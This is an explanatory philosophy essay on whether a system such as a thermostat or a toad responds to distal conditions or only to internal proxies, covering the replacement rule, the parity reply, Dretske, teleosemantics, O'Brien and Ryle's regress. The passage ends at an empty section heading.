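# Does a system respond to a condition in the world or only to an internal proxy? The regress objection to attributing content

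## What it means for a state to be about something outside the system

People describe many simple systems as responding to conditions in their surroundings. They say that a thermostat responds to room temperature and that a toad's brain responds to prey. The regress objection, an argument in the philosophy of mind, challenges these descriptions. Warm air affects the thermostat's switch only by bending a metal strip, and prey affects the toad's brain only through a pattern of light on the retina. The objector concludes that each system responds to the nearer thing and not to the distant one. This step relies on the *replacement rule*, under which a system that responds to X only by way of Y responds to Y and not to X. The rule then applies to the nearer thing too, and to whatever is nearer still. Defenders of the ordinary descriptions give the *parity reply*, that all mechanisms respond to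 conditions through intermediate effects, so an intermediary alone cannot show that a system fails to respond to the distant condition.

The dispute matters because many philosophers try to explain how a physical state can be about something by starting from what the state responds to. On this view, a state of the toad's brain is about prey partly because it responds to prey. But if the toad responds only to its own retina, its brain states are presumably about its retina, and the same argument would apply to human perception.

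### Content and error

The *content* of a state is what the state is about, or what it presents as being so. Because it has content, a state can be correct or incorrect. The belief that today is sunny is true if the sun is out and false otherwise. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau (2016) describes every representation as dividing the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not. Different contents divide the possibilities differently, so on a cold, bright day the belief that it is sunny is true and the belief that it is hot is false.

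Most effects have no such standard. Smoke in a forest comes from fire and measles spots come from measles, and in an everyday sense the smoke means fire and the spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If Colleen has a rash but no measles, her spots do not mean measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles," however, keeps its meaning even when she is well and the sentence is false. Thoughts can also be false without losing their meaning, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the source of the example, treats mental content as a kind of non-natural meaning.

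*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content doesn't match how things are. For example, someone might glimpse crumpled paper blowing down a street and see it as a cat. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to distinguish the state in the viewer's head, its target on this occasion (the paper), and its content (*cat*). The error is the mismatch between target and content. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would have no content, so a theory of content fails if it leaves no room for error.

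### A worm, a toad and the links between them

A worm crawls past a toad and the toad snaps at it. Between the two events lies a chain of causes.

| Link | Where it is | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The worm | In front of the toad | Distal condition |
| Light reflected from the worm | Between worm and eye | Intermediate link outside the body |
| Image on the retina | The toad's sensory surface | Proximal stimulus |
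| Signal in the optic nerve | Inside the toad | Internal proxy |
| Brain state R | Inside the toad | Internal proxy, and the state whose content is in question |
| The snap | The toad's behaviour | Output |

On the simplest view, a state R is about whatever reliably causes it. Philosophers call this the *crude causal theory*. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) defines it as the view that R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes Rs.

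The crude theory has a well-known difficulty with error. Joan has a belief of a type that cats usually cause, but this time a small fox causes it. We would ordinarily say she has mistaken the fox for a cat. On the crude theory, however, the fox is now one of the causes, so the belief had the content *a cat or a small fox is present* all along, and Joan was right. The same reasoning makes every apparent error a correct representation. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

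Foxes and cats are rival causes at the same distance from Joan. The *distality problem* concerns causes at different distances along a single chain, and it would remain even if no one ever mistook a fox for a cat. The worm, the light, the retinal image and the nerve signal all cause R. When all goes well these links occur together, so reliability gives no reason to prefer one of them. If "always" is read strictly, the nearer links are better candidates, because a decoy can put the same image on the retina with no worm present. Other senses raise the same problem. When a person hears a dog, the candidates include the dog, the sound, the vibration of the eardrum and the motion of the stapes, a small bone in the middle ear.

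A natural repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, an idea Dennis Stampe brought into the debate in 1977. This rules out hallucinogens, electrodes in the brain, and distant foxes in fog. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories points out, a dog seen up close in good light still casts an image on the retina. The repair therefore doesn't determine which link in the causal chain the state is about.

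If human perception presented only a stream of light or a pattern of firing in the retina, it would make little sense for a person who sees a chair across the room to walk over and sit on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses this example to argue that a theory of content has to assign distal contents at least some of the time. The argument counts against a theory that always picks the nearest link, but it leaves open which link R is about in a toad, whose snap might need only a fixed connection between retina and tongue.

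### Which link, and which property of the link

Suppose R is about the thing in front of the toad and nothing nearer. That thing is a worm, food, and something small that moves. R could represent it as any of these, and what counts as a mistake by the toad depends on which.

Two thought experiments separate the question of which link in the causal chain R is about from the question of which property R attributes to it. In the first, an experimenter pulls a scrap of cardboard past the toad, and the toad snaps. R is wrong if its content is *food there* but right if its content is *something small and moving there*, and both contents concern an object in the world. In the second, an apparatus projects a moving spot directly onto the toad's retina, with nothing in front of the animal. Both of those contents are then false, and only a content about the retinal image is true.

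Much of the literature treats these questions as one, under the heading of functional indeterminacy. Fred Dretske's 1986 discussion, which shaped much of the later debate, did not separate them, although the link seems to have been his main concern. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes the distality problem from two difficulties about properties. Fodor raised one of these. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide in a frog's habitat, then snapping at one is as useful to the frog as snapping at the other, so usefulness cannot determine which of them the frog's state represents. The same reasoning applies to toads and worms. Karen Neander raised the other difficulty, which requires the notion of function and comes up below.

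The regress objection is about which link in the causal chain a state represents. Even a good argument that the toad represents small moving things rather than food does not support the objection, because a small moving thing in the grass is as far from the toad's brain as a meal is.

### Functions, and theories that use them

A column of mercury in a glass tube rises with the temperature, but its height also depends on atmospheric pressure, so the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. Which of the two it measures is determined by its function, not by the causes of its height. A thermometer gets its function from the people who make and use it. But people's intentions are already about things, so a theory meant to explain how states come to be about things cannot rely on them. It has to appeal to functions that arise without a designer.

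Biology supplies a candidate in the *selected-effects function* of a part, which is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, and so helped spread the genes for hearts, while the thumping was only a by-product. The function of a heart is therefore to pump. Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, likewise identifies a part's function as whatever past items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection to favour the underlying genotype.

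Because this kind of function depends on history, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A function can even go unfulfilled most of the time. Papineau's example is sperm, nearly all of which die before they reach an egg. Several philosophers hold that learning, like evolution, can confer functions. The main rival account, which goes back to Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, whatever the part's past. Critics reply that this account handles malfunction badly, and the possibility of malfunction is what makes functions attractive for a theory of error.

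*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that derive a state's content from the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On these theories, a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition those functions require.

Theories in this family disagree over which functions count. For Dretske and Neander, content depends on how a state is produced: R is about whatever the toad's visual system has the function of detecting or, in Neander's version, of responding to. For Ruth Millikan and Papineau, it depends on how the state is used. In Papineau's scheme, a system that has the function of achieving an end E takes in R and produces behaviour B. The content of R is the condition C that would ensure that B brings about E. He illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes hearers look up, which is sensible when an eagle is overhead, so the call means *eagle*.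 It would still mean *eagle* even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

Theories of production and theories of use tend to differ on which properties a state represents. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting nutrition. On a theory of production, the frog's visual state therefore represents *something small, dark and moving*. On Millikan's theory of use, it represents *frog food*, because only food allows the prey-catching system to do its job of feeding the frog.

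The contrast between the heart's pumping and its thumping doesn't settle whether the frog's state is about small moving things or about food, because, as Neander points out, selection usually favours a trait for a whole series of effects. In her example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which raises its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then graze on higher ground, where the richer summer pasture improves its health and its chances of reproducing. All of these effects helped to spread the gene. Similarly, detecting small moving things and eating the meals that followed both helped ancestral frogs, so neither was a mere accompaniment like the heart's noise.

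Theories of use face a version of this difficulty on the output side. When a frog catches an insect, the catch leads to swallowing, then to nutrients in the blood, then to offspring. Why should R not mean *stomach filler*, or *reproduction enhancer*? Papineau answers with Neander's idea of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have at the level of analysis where the part first appears as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump, since the lungs may be to blame if oxygen fails to circulate. Likewise, if a frog catches an insect but cannot digest it, the fault does not lie with the prey-catching system, whose specific function ends with the catch. So for Papineau the content is *flying insect there*. This answer depends on a principled way of dividing an animal into systems, and Papineau had earlier thought the frog's state indeterminate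 for lack of one.

Functions only partly settle which link in the causal chain a state is about. Ancestral toads detected worms by detecting the light that worms reflect, so selection for detecting the worm was also selection for detecting the light. A theory that bases content on how a state is produced therefore needs a further principle to favor the worm. A theory that bases content on how the state is used can include the food, because food is what nourishes a frog, but it may not exclude the light and the retinal image, because a frog can't use food it can't detect and normally needs both to detect it. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry therefore leaves it unclear whether Millikan's account excludes these nearer links or only adds the food to them.

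### When a regress does damage

An infinite regress is a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Some regresses are harmless. In the standard axioms of arithmetic, every natural number has a successor that is always a new number, so the numbers never run out. Almost nobody objects to this, because there was never any reason to think the numbers were finite.

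The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives a contrasting case. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain of lenders is finite, the last lender is a bag short, and Anne's sugar came from that person. If the chain has no end, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is short of one. Each step in the endless chain postpones the explanation of where the sugar came from, so the explanation is never given.

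The two cases differ in whether each member must get the feature being explained from the next, not in the length of the series. Each lender can pass on sugar only because someone else has passed it on to her. Bob Hale calls explanations with this structure transmissive, meaning that the next member must already have the feature being explained. If an explanation doesn't require this, the series can be infinite without harm. Some philosophers are more lenient even about transmissive explanations. Ricki Bliss argues that when each thing in a chain depends on another for its existence, the next member provides a good explanation of each one, but nothing explains why the chain has any members at all. That is a defect if one set out to explain why there are any members, but not if one set out to explain why each member exists.

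The claim that a toad responds to worms is therefore compatible with a causal chain of any length, even an endless one. The threat comes from a rule that each link replaces the one before it as the thing the toad responds to, because any answer we give is then immediately replaced by the next link.

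## The thermostat: air temperature or the bend of a metal strip

A thermostat has few parts, and with the cover off, its owner can watch each one act on the next. The sensing part of a traditional thermostat is a bimetallic strip, made of two thin strips of different metals joined along their whole length. If a ten-centimetre strip of steel and copper warms by ten degrees Celsius, the steel side lengthens by about 0.012 millimetres and the copper side by about 0.017. The two sides can't slide past each other, so the strip bends, and its free end moves sideways much further than either metal lengthens.

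The free end carries an electrical contact. When the room air cools, the strip cools with it and bends until the contact touches a fixed screw. This completes a low-voltage circuit, and the current opens a gas valve so that the furnace burns. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contact breaks, the valve closes and the furnace stops. Many models add a small magnet that holds the contact closed until the temperature has risen by several degrees, which keeps the furnace from switching on and off in short bursts.

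People say, in both ordinary speech and technical writing, that a thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. For example, NetLogo's *Thermostat*, the documentation for a simulation in a public library of models, describes a thermostat as a device that responds to a room's temperature to keep it at a desired level.

### The objection in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its parts appear separately in published philosophical work on causation, information and perception, but no published text seems to combine them in this form.

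1. If someone holds a lit match near the strip, the furnace stops, although the room is still cold.
2. If someone wraps a warm strip in perfect insulation, the furnace stays off however cold the room becomes.
3. So the temperature of the room affects the furnace only by way of the temperature of the strip.
4. If a condition X affects what a system does only by way of Y, the system responds to Y and not to X.
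5. So the thermostat responds to the temperature of the strip and not to the temperature of the room.

The match experiment is easy to perform, the insulation experiment is a harmless idealisation, and step 3 is a fair summary of how the device works. A defender of the ordinary description can accept all of this, agreeing that the thermostat responds to the temperature of its strip and adding that it also responds to the temperature of the room. Only step 4, the replacement rule, supports the words "and not" in the conclusion.

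Step 4 uses "affects" in its first half so that the objector's principle at least doesn't contradict itself. If the rule began "if a system responds to X only by way of Y", that clause would imply that the system responds to X, and the conclusion would deny it.

### Applying the rule again

The rule isn't limited to rooms or to conditions outside a device, so it applies to the strip's temperature, which affects the furnace only by changing the strip's curvature. Every later link in the causal chain also has a match like the one the objector cites.

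| Candidate | Experiment | Outcome | What the rule puts in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the room | Warm the strip with a match | Furnace stops in a cold room | Temperature of the strip |
| Temperature of the strip | Push the cold strip away from the screw | Furnace stops with a cold strip | Curvature of the strip |
| Curvature of the strip | Slip paper between contact and screw | Furnace stops with the strip pressed towards the screw | Electrical contact |
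| Electrical contact | Cut the wire to the valve | Furnace stops with the contacts touching | Current in the wire |
| Current in the wire | Jam the gas valve shut | Furnace stops with the current flowing | Opening of the valve |

The insulation has counterparts too. A clamp that holds the strip in one shape, for example, makes its temperature irrelevant to the furnace.

The objector could also have started the regress further from the strip, with the temperature of the room as a whole. Green Building Advisor's *Troubleshooting Ductless Temperature Control*, an article for the building trade, notes that installers usually put thermostats on interior walls, three and a half to five feet above the floor and away from sunlight and appliances. It calls the temperature there "a pretty good proxy" for the temperatures the occupants experience. By the replacement rule, then, the thermostat responds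 to the temperature of the air beside the wall rather than that of the whole room, even before we consider the strip.

At the output end, the result depends on whether the chain of causes has a last link. If some finer physical process lies between any two links we name, there is always a further link, so the rule replaces every candidate and the thermostat responds to nothing. If the chain does end, the rule leaves only the last link before the output. When the output is the burning of gas, that link is the opening of the valve. But a timer or a humidity sensor could open the same valve, so the rule would imply that all three devices respond to the same thing. Under the same rule, a driver who brakes at a red light would respond only to the last event in her leg before it moved.

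The objector's reasoning leads to a contradiction well before the end of the series. According to step 5, the thermostat responds to the temperature of the strip. Applying the rule once more implies that it doesn't, because the strip's temperature acts only through its curvature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar fault in Plato's theory of Forms, according to which large things are large because they participate in a Form, largeness, which is itself large. If no Form can participate in itself, a second Form has to account for what the first has in common with the large things, then a third, and so on. But the theory also implies that largeness, being large, participates in largeness. So the principles that produce the series contradict one another, and they would be unacceptable even if an infinity of Forms were not a problem. Daniel Nolan holds that in such cases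 the regress and the contradiction reveal the same defect.

An objector can remove the contradiction by keeping only the negative half of the rule, that the system doesn't respond to X if X acts only by way of Y. As already described, the thermostat then responds either to nothing or only to the last link. Someone who wants to abolish talk of responding might accept this. But it doesn't help someone who set out to show that the thermostat responds to its strip *instead of* the room, because the weakened rule excludes the strip's temperature for the same reason it excludes the room's.

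### Responding by way of effects

The parity reply rejects the rule, since it is hard to see how a mechanism could respond to a condition except through that condition's effects. Pressing a car's accelerator pedal moves the throttle, which changes the engine's speed. If the pedal is disconnected from the throttle, pressing it does nothing, but nobody concludes that the engine had never responded to the pedal. Insulating the strip is the same kind of disconnection, and it shows that the thermostat needs the strip to respond to the room.

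Fred Dretske's theory of information includes a principle opposite to the replacement rule. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, calls it the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, the sound in a hallway carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. On this view, the intermediate link passes on information about the earlier one rather than replacing it.

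The principle depends on a strict definition. For Dretske, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. With a lower threshold, information could fail to reach the end of a chain although every link had passed it on. If the threshold were 0.9 and each of two links reached 0.91, the chain as a whole might reach only about 0.83, the product of the two.

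The definition gives "respond" a usable sense that excludes some cases. Suppose a thermometer in one house reads 72°F and the house next door is also at 72°F. The thermometer carries information about its own room but not the neighbour's, because its reading would have been different if its own room had been at another temperature, but the same whatever the temperature next door. A thermostat likewise responds to its own room and not to the one next door, even though its metal strip stands between it and the air.

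If carrying information requires certainty, the objector can point out that someone could be holding a match to the strip, so its bend doesn't make it certain that the room is warm. Dretske answers that all measurement takes some conditions as fixed. The spring in a measuring instrument could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. Engineers set such possibilities aside when they treat a good instrument as a noiseless channel. If they counted every conceivable disturbance, no signal would carry information about anything. By this standard, a strip can carry information about the room until someone holds a match to it.

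Dretske concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. An objector may insist that we count cases where a match heats the strip. But then we should also count cases where a finger presses on the strip or paper sits between the contacts, and the strip's temperature loses its connection with the furnace for the same reason that the room's temperature does.

### Feedback from the furnace

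The phrase "responds by way of effects" can also mean something else for a thermostat, because some of those effects are its own. The thermostat switches on the furnace, which warms the air, and its next movement depends on that warmer air. NetLogo describes this as feedback control, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to the effects of its earlier behaviour.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding essay of cybernetics, separated two engineering uses of "feedback". In the broad use, a device returns some of its output energy as input, as an amplifier may do by adding part of its output to the incoming signal. In the narrow use, called negative feedback, the gap between the device's present state and a goal controls the device, which cuts back any output that would overshoot. The essay proposed defining teleological, or goal-directed, behaviour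 as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A thermostat fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement isn't directed at a final condition.

Each event in a thermostat's operation comes after its cause, though a future state, the warm room, may seem to draw the furnace into action. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had defined it to require a cause that comes later than its effect, and their own definition drops that requirement. Suppose that at seven o'clock the air is at 17°C and the contact closes. By half past seven the furnace has warmed the air to 21°C, and a minute later the strip has bent far enough to break the contact. The cold air at seven started the furnace, and the warm air at half past seven stopped it but had no influence on the start. There is a circle only among kinds of event: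 air warms strips, strips switch furnaces and furnaces warm air.

The thermostat's feedback keeps both the room and the strip near the temperature on the dial, so the defender can't cite that feedback alone as a reason to prefer the room. Suppose the dial is at 20°C and a lamp keeps the strip three degrees warmer than the air. The furnace stops when the strip reaches 20°C, but the air has reached only 17°C. The room stays about three degrees too cold for as long as the lamp is on, while the strip stays near 20°C. If a system responds to whatever its feedback holds steady, this case supports the objector's claim that the thermostat responds to the strip.

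This point fails, though, because the same test also counts against the strip's temperature. A tiny weight on the free end would alter the strip's curvature at every temperature. The furnace would run or stay off until the contact returned to its switching position, leaving the strip at the wrong temperature. The dial works similarly. In a common design, a lever turns the post at the centre of a coiled strip so that the contact closes at a different temperature. Feedback normally stabilises every link in the loop. When the links stop varying together, it stabilises the one nearest the switch, so feedback can't be what identifies room temperature as the condition the thermostat responds to.

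Responding also shouldn't require feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that a frog strikes at a fly too quickly for any new signal from the fly to alter the movement, and the same is presumably true of a toad's snap. If a system responded only to conditions that steer its behaviour while it is under way, a thermostat would respond to its room but a striking frog wouldn't respond to its prey. The parity reply should therefore rely only on mediation, which the thermostat and the frog have in common.

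### Where the objector might stop

The objector may accept that the rule needs a limit and look for a principled one. The system's boundary is an obvious candidate. The thermostat would then respond to the temperature at the surface of its strip, and the rule wouldn't apply any further in.

This does select a single link once someone has drawn the boundary, but people draw it to suit their purposes. An electrician may treat everything inside the plastic case as the device, while an engineer who studies the heating of the whole house may include the furnace and the air. Even if everyone agrees on the boundary, the objector must still explain why the thermostat can respond only to conditions inside it. The strip's temperature affects the furnace only through the strip's curvature, just as the room's temperature affects it only through the strip. If the curvature doesn't prevent the thermostat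 from responding to the strip's temperature, it is unclear why the strip should prevent it from responding to the room's.

The boundary is less arbitrary for creatures with sense organs, and some philosophers have stopped there. James's *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* describes a long debate between W. V. O. Quine and his student Donald Davidson about which stimuli cause speakers to utter sentences about their surroundings. Quine chose the stimulation of the speaker's sensory receptors, and Davidson chose the objects themselves. James thinks this debate led Davidson to his model of triangulation, in which two creatures interact with each other and with an object that both perceive. Their two causal chains meet at the object. Similarly, two thermostats in the same room have separate strips but share the air. This may favor the shared cause, but anyone who prefers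 the nearer cause can still pair each speaker's words with that speaker's own receptors, and each thermostat's switching with its own strip. The replacement rule can't decide between Quine and Davidson, because receptors, like objects, act on speech only through further links.

A different limit comes from probability theory. One factor, A, *screens off* another, B, from an outcome C if

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A), but P(C | A) ≠ P(C | B).

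A screens off B from C if, once A is given, B makes no further difference to the probability of C. If matches and lamps sometimes heat a thermostat's strip, the strip's temperature screens off the room's temperature from the furnace's behaviour. So perhaps a system responds to whichever link in the causal chain screens off the others from its behaviour.

But the curvature in turn screens off the strip's temperature, and the contact screens off the curvature. Each link screens off the ones before it, and the last link before the output is the only one that no later link screens off, which brings us back to the valve. Screening off also depends on occasional disturbances. If the air and the strip always had the same temperature, the two probabilities would be equal and neither would screen off the other.

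A factor that is screened off may still have an influence. Atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, and the barometer has no effect on the storm. A car's throttle position screens off the pedal from the engine's speed, but the pedal does affect the engine. The pattern of probabilities is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it that a system fails to respond to what is screened off.

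The match suggests a more practical test: change a link and see whether the output changes. This distinguishes a barometer from a pedal, since forcing a barometer's needle upwards won't stop a storm, whereas pressing the pedal speeds up the engine. The room's air temperature passes the test, because opening a window on a winter night will start the furnace. But the strip's temperature, its curvature, the contact and the current all pass too, so the test gives no reason to stop the regress at one link rather than another.

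The objector could tighten the test by requiring that the change make a difference while every other link stays fixed. The room's temperature then fails, because it makes no difference if the strip's temperature can't change. The strip's temperature also fails, because it makes no difference if the curvature can't change, so again only the last link passes. Of the proposed limits, then, only the boundary selects the strip's surface, and the decision to draw it there is not based on the fact of mediation.

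### What the reply leaves open

The parity reply shows that mediation doesn't rule out responding, but not that the thermostat responds to the room rather than the strip. In the reply's sense of "respond", the device responds to the room, the strip's temperature, the curvature and the contact, so responding alone can't determine which of them a state is about. Dretske similarly says that a signal has no unique informational content, since one piece of information is usually nested in another, as the fact that the button is pressed is nested in the bell's ringing.

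The distality problem remains, which *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates with a snake and a snake-shaped impression on the retina. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perceptual representations have distal content, and argues that this is a fundamental problem for theories that derive content from the inputs of a perceptual system. Considering the strength of the connection does not obviously solve the problem, because measures of information tend to favour the nearer cause. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, raise four difficulties for recent informational theories, one of which is that they attribute content at the wrong distance.

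Responding in this thin sense may not give a state any content. A bimetallic strip in a drawer bends when the drawer warms up, and a water pipe may burst in a frost. Both respond to temperature, yet neither gets anything right or wrong. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a related objection to teleosemantics, claiming that it explains only a poorer relation between cognitive states and the world and cannot explain a richer one. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, defend teleosemantics against them. The parity reply is neutral in that dispute, since an opponent of content can accept that toads respond to worms and still hold that nothing in a toad is true or false.

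Suppose the bend of the strip has the content *the room is warm*. If a match heats the strip in a cold room, the bend misrepresents the room. If the content is only *the strip is warm*, the bend is correct in that case, but it would be incorrect if a finger bent a cold strip. If the content is only the strip's curvature, the bend can never be incorrect, because it occurs only when the strip is curved in that way. Each narrower content allows fewer errors, and the last allows none. Anyone who holds that content requires the possibility of error therefore has a reason to reject the curvature as the content, but not yet a reason to prefer the room's temperature to the strip's.

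People who make and use thermostats judge them by the room's air temperature. Green Building Advisor's list of common complaints about ductless heat pumps includes one from an owner who set the unit to 72°F and found that the thermometer on the coffee table never rose above 67°F. The complaint makes sense only if the equipment is supposed to control the air where people sit. A furnace also keeps giving out heat for a short time after it switches off, so a thermostat that waited for the air to reach the chosen temperature would let the room get too warm. Many manufacturers therefore add a small electrical heater, called an anticipator, which warms the strip while the furnace is running so that the contact breaks a little early. The anticipator makes the strip warmer than the air in order to keep the air at the right temperature, and it would have no purpose if the thermostat's job were to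 keep the strip's temperature in line with the dial.

This is good evidence that the thermostat's function concerns the room. But that function, like a thermometer's, comes from people's intentions, so it can't be part of a general explanation of content. Under Jonathan Bennett's unity condition, the thermostat would have no content of its own, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

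### O'Brien's challenge to Dretske

Dretske used the thermostat in 1988 to explain how a state's content could help to cause behaviour. On his account, an internal state must indicate an external condition and cause a movement, and its connection to the condition must explain why it causes that movement. He proposed that this happens when a design process recruits the state to cause the movement because of what the state indicates. A manufacturer makes a bimetallic strip part of a furnace switch because its bending indicates the temperature of the room, which gives the strip the function of indicating that temperature. In animals, evolution or learning does the recruiting.

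The philosopher Gerard O'Brien argues that the thermostat doesn't meet Dretske's requirement. He distinguishes two relations between the strip and the air. One is causal, since changes in air temperature change the strip. The other is a systematic correspondence, in which the order of the strip's curvatures mirrors the order of the temperatures. To determine which relation explains the control of the furnace, O'Brien imagines removing each in turn. If the curvature matched the air temperature by coincidence, with no causal connection, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If the air heated a strip that kept its shape, the causal connection would remain, but the furnace wouldn't come on at the right times. He concludes that the causal relation helps to bring about the correspondence, and that only the correspondence explains how the thermostat can control the furnace.

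The example of the rigid strip is weaker than it looks, because Dretske's account concerns the state that works the switch, the strip's curvature, and the air doesn't change the curvature of a rigid strip. A better example for O'Brien would be a strip whose curvature varied with temperature in a scrambled order, bending a lot at 10°C, hardly at all at 11°C and a moderate amount at 12°C. If each temperature produced a different curvature, the curvature would indicate the temperature perfectly. But a switch that closed beyond a certain curvature would start the furnace at a scattered set of temperatures, so indication alone would be useless to a simple switch, as O'Brien claims.

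Dretske can reply that the coincidental match would explain why the furnace came on at the right time on one occasion, but not why the manufacturer put a strip in the switch, since a manufacturer wouldn't rely on a coincidence to keep a product working. Dretske's causal relation does explain why the strip was put there, and therefore why its bending now controls a furnace. So O'Brien better explains how the strip operates the switch, while Dretske better explains how it came to be there. They disagree about whether the first explanation has to involve content.

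O'Brien proposes to base content on resemblance. A portrait resembles its sitter by sharing properties such as shape and colour, but it is implausible that brain states share the shapes and colours of what they represent. He therefore relies on second-order resemblance, in which the relations among one set of things mirror the relations among another. The strip's curvatures resemble air temperatures in this way. If one temperature lies between two others, the strip's curvature at that temperature lies between its curvatures at the other two.

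Critics object that this kind of resemblance leaves content massively indeterminate, because the curvatures mirror anything with the same ordering. They mirror the temperatures of the air, but also the heights of mercury in a thermometer or the pressures of gas in a sealed bulb, anywhere. A bigger problem for the present question is that they also mirror the temperatures of the strip itself.

O'Brien answers that resemblance doesn't have to fix content by itself, because a representation also needs what he calls interpretation. In a simple device, interpretation is only a change in how the device is disposed to behave, so it requires no inner reader. The thermostat's dispositions concern the temperature of the surrounding air, so the strip's curvatures, as a set, represent air temperatures. Resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents.

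The answer handles the distant mercury well, because the furnace has no effect on it. It is less helpful in choosing between the air and the strip, because the furnace changes the temperature of both. When a lamp makes the strip warmer than the air, the thermostat's dispositions keep the strip at the temperature on the dial and leave the air too cold. O'Brien would need another reason to say that these dispositions are directed at the air, such as people's purpose in installing thermostats.

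## The map reader and the brain: must something inside interpret the proxy?

O'Brien's claim that interpretation requires no inner reader answers a second regress, which doesn't depend on how many links lie between the air and the switch. A street map of Lyon is ink on paper. It is about Lyon because some people drew it to show the streets and others read it that way. If an internal proxy in a toad's brain is a kind of map, then something in the toad presumably has to read it, and a reader who takes a mark to stand for a street needs a thought about the mark. The inner reader would therefore need a further state about the proxy, and that state would need its own reader.

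In *Teleosemantics!*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2023) finds this regress in the popular comparison of beliefs to maps and the world to a territory. Demski points out that map-makers and map-readers give a paper map its meaning only through their own beliefs, which the comparison was supposed to explain. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes the same difficulty in psychology. People reason according to what their thoughts mean, so it can seem that something must understand the thoughts and apply the rules of reason to them. This would be a homunculus, a complete little person in the head, whose own thinking the theory would leave unexplained.

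The parity reply shows that a toad can respond to a worm through any number of intermediate effects, but an objector can accept this and still hold that none of those effects is about a worm until something interprets it.

### The premise shared with Ryle's argument

The best-known regress of this shape concerns intelligent action. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently only when they first consider a suitable rule and then carry it out. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe inwardly before cooking from it. But people can also consider rules well or badly. A man about to dive in after a drowning swimmer would be thinking badly if he called to mind a cooking recipe. If he thinks sensibly, the legend requires him to have first thought sensibly about which rule to consider. That thinking would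 require earlier sensible thinking, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Ryle doesn't state exactly which claims generate the regress. Gratton (1997), in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*, reconstructs them as two premises. The explicit one is that intelligent planning precedes every intelligent act, and the unstated one is that intelligent planning is itself an intelligent act. The regress of readers also has an explicit premise and an unstated one.

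| | Intelligent action | Inner readers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the feature comes from | An act is intelligent because intelligent planning preceded it | A state has content because a reader understood it |
| Why the source needs the feature too | Intelligent planning is an intelligent act | A reader understands a state by having another state with content |
| Result | Every intelligent act needs another before it | Every state with content needs another to interpret it |

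Both arguments assume that a thing can have the feature only by inheriting it from something else that already has it. In the legend, as Ryle describes it, a performance "inherits all its title to intelligence" from earlier planning. This premise makes the explanation transmissive in Hale's sense, like the one that traces Anne's sugar through a chain of lenders.

Gratton adds that if every teacher learned from a teacher, the series of teachers is endless only if each learned from a new one. Otherwise, one of them might be self-taught, or a few might have taught one another. Someone who believes in inner readers could likewise propose that two brain states interpret each other. That would keep the number of readers finite, but it wouldn't explain content, because each state would get its content from the other.

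Ryle denies that a sensible act inherits its good sense from a separate act of thinking. He holds that acting sensibly is a single activity, which differs from acting foolishly in how the person carries it out. Witty people make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. Rules also can't be enough, since a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles still has to know how to apply them. The point about rules applies to inner readers too. If a toad can already act on a signal, it doesn't need a further state with the content *this signal means worm*, and if it couldn't act on that further state, having it wouldn't help.

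Paper maps inherit their meaning from people, so the premise is true of them. The regress shows only that the premise can't be true of everything that has content. An opponent could conclude that nothing has content, but then the opponent's own belief in the argument would have no content either.

### Use without reading

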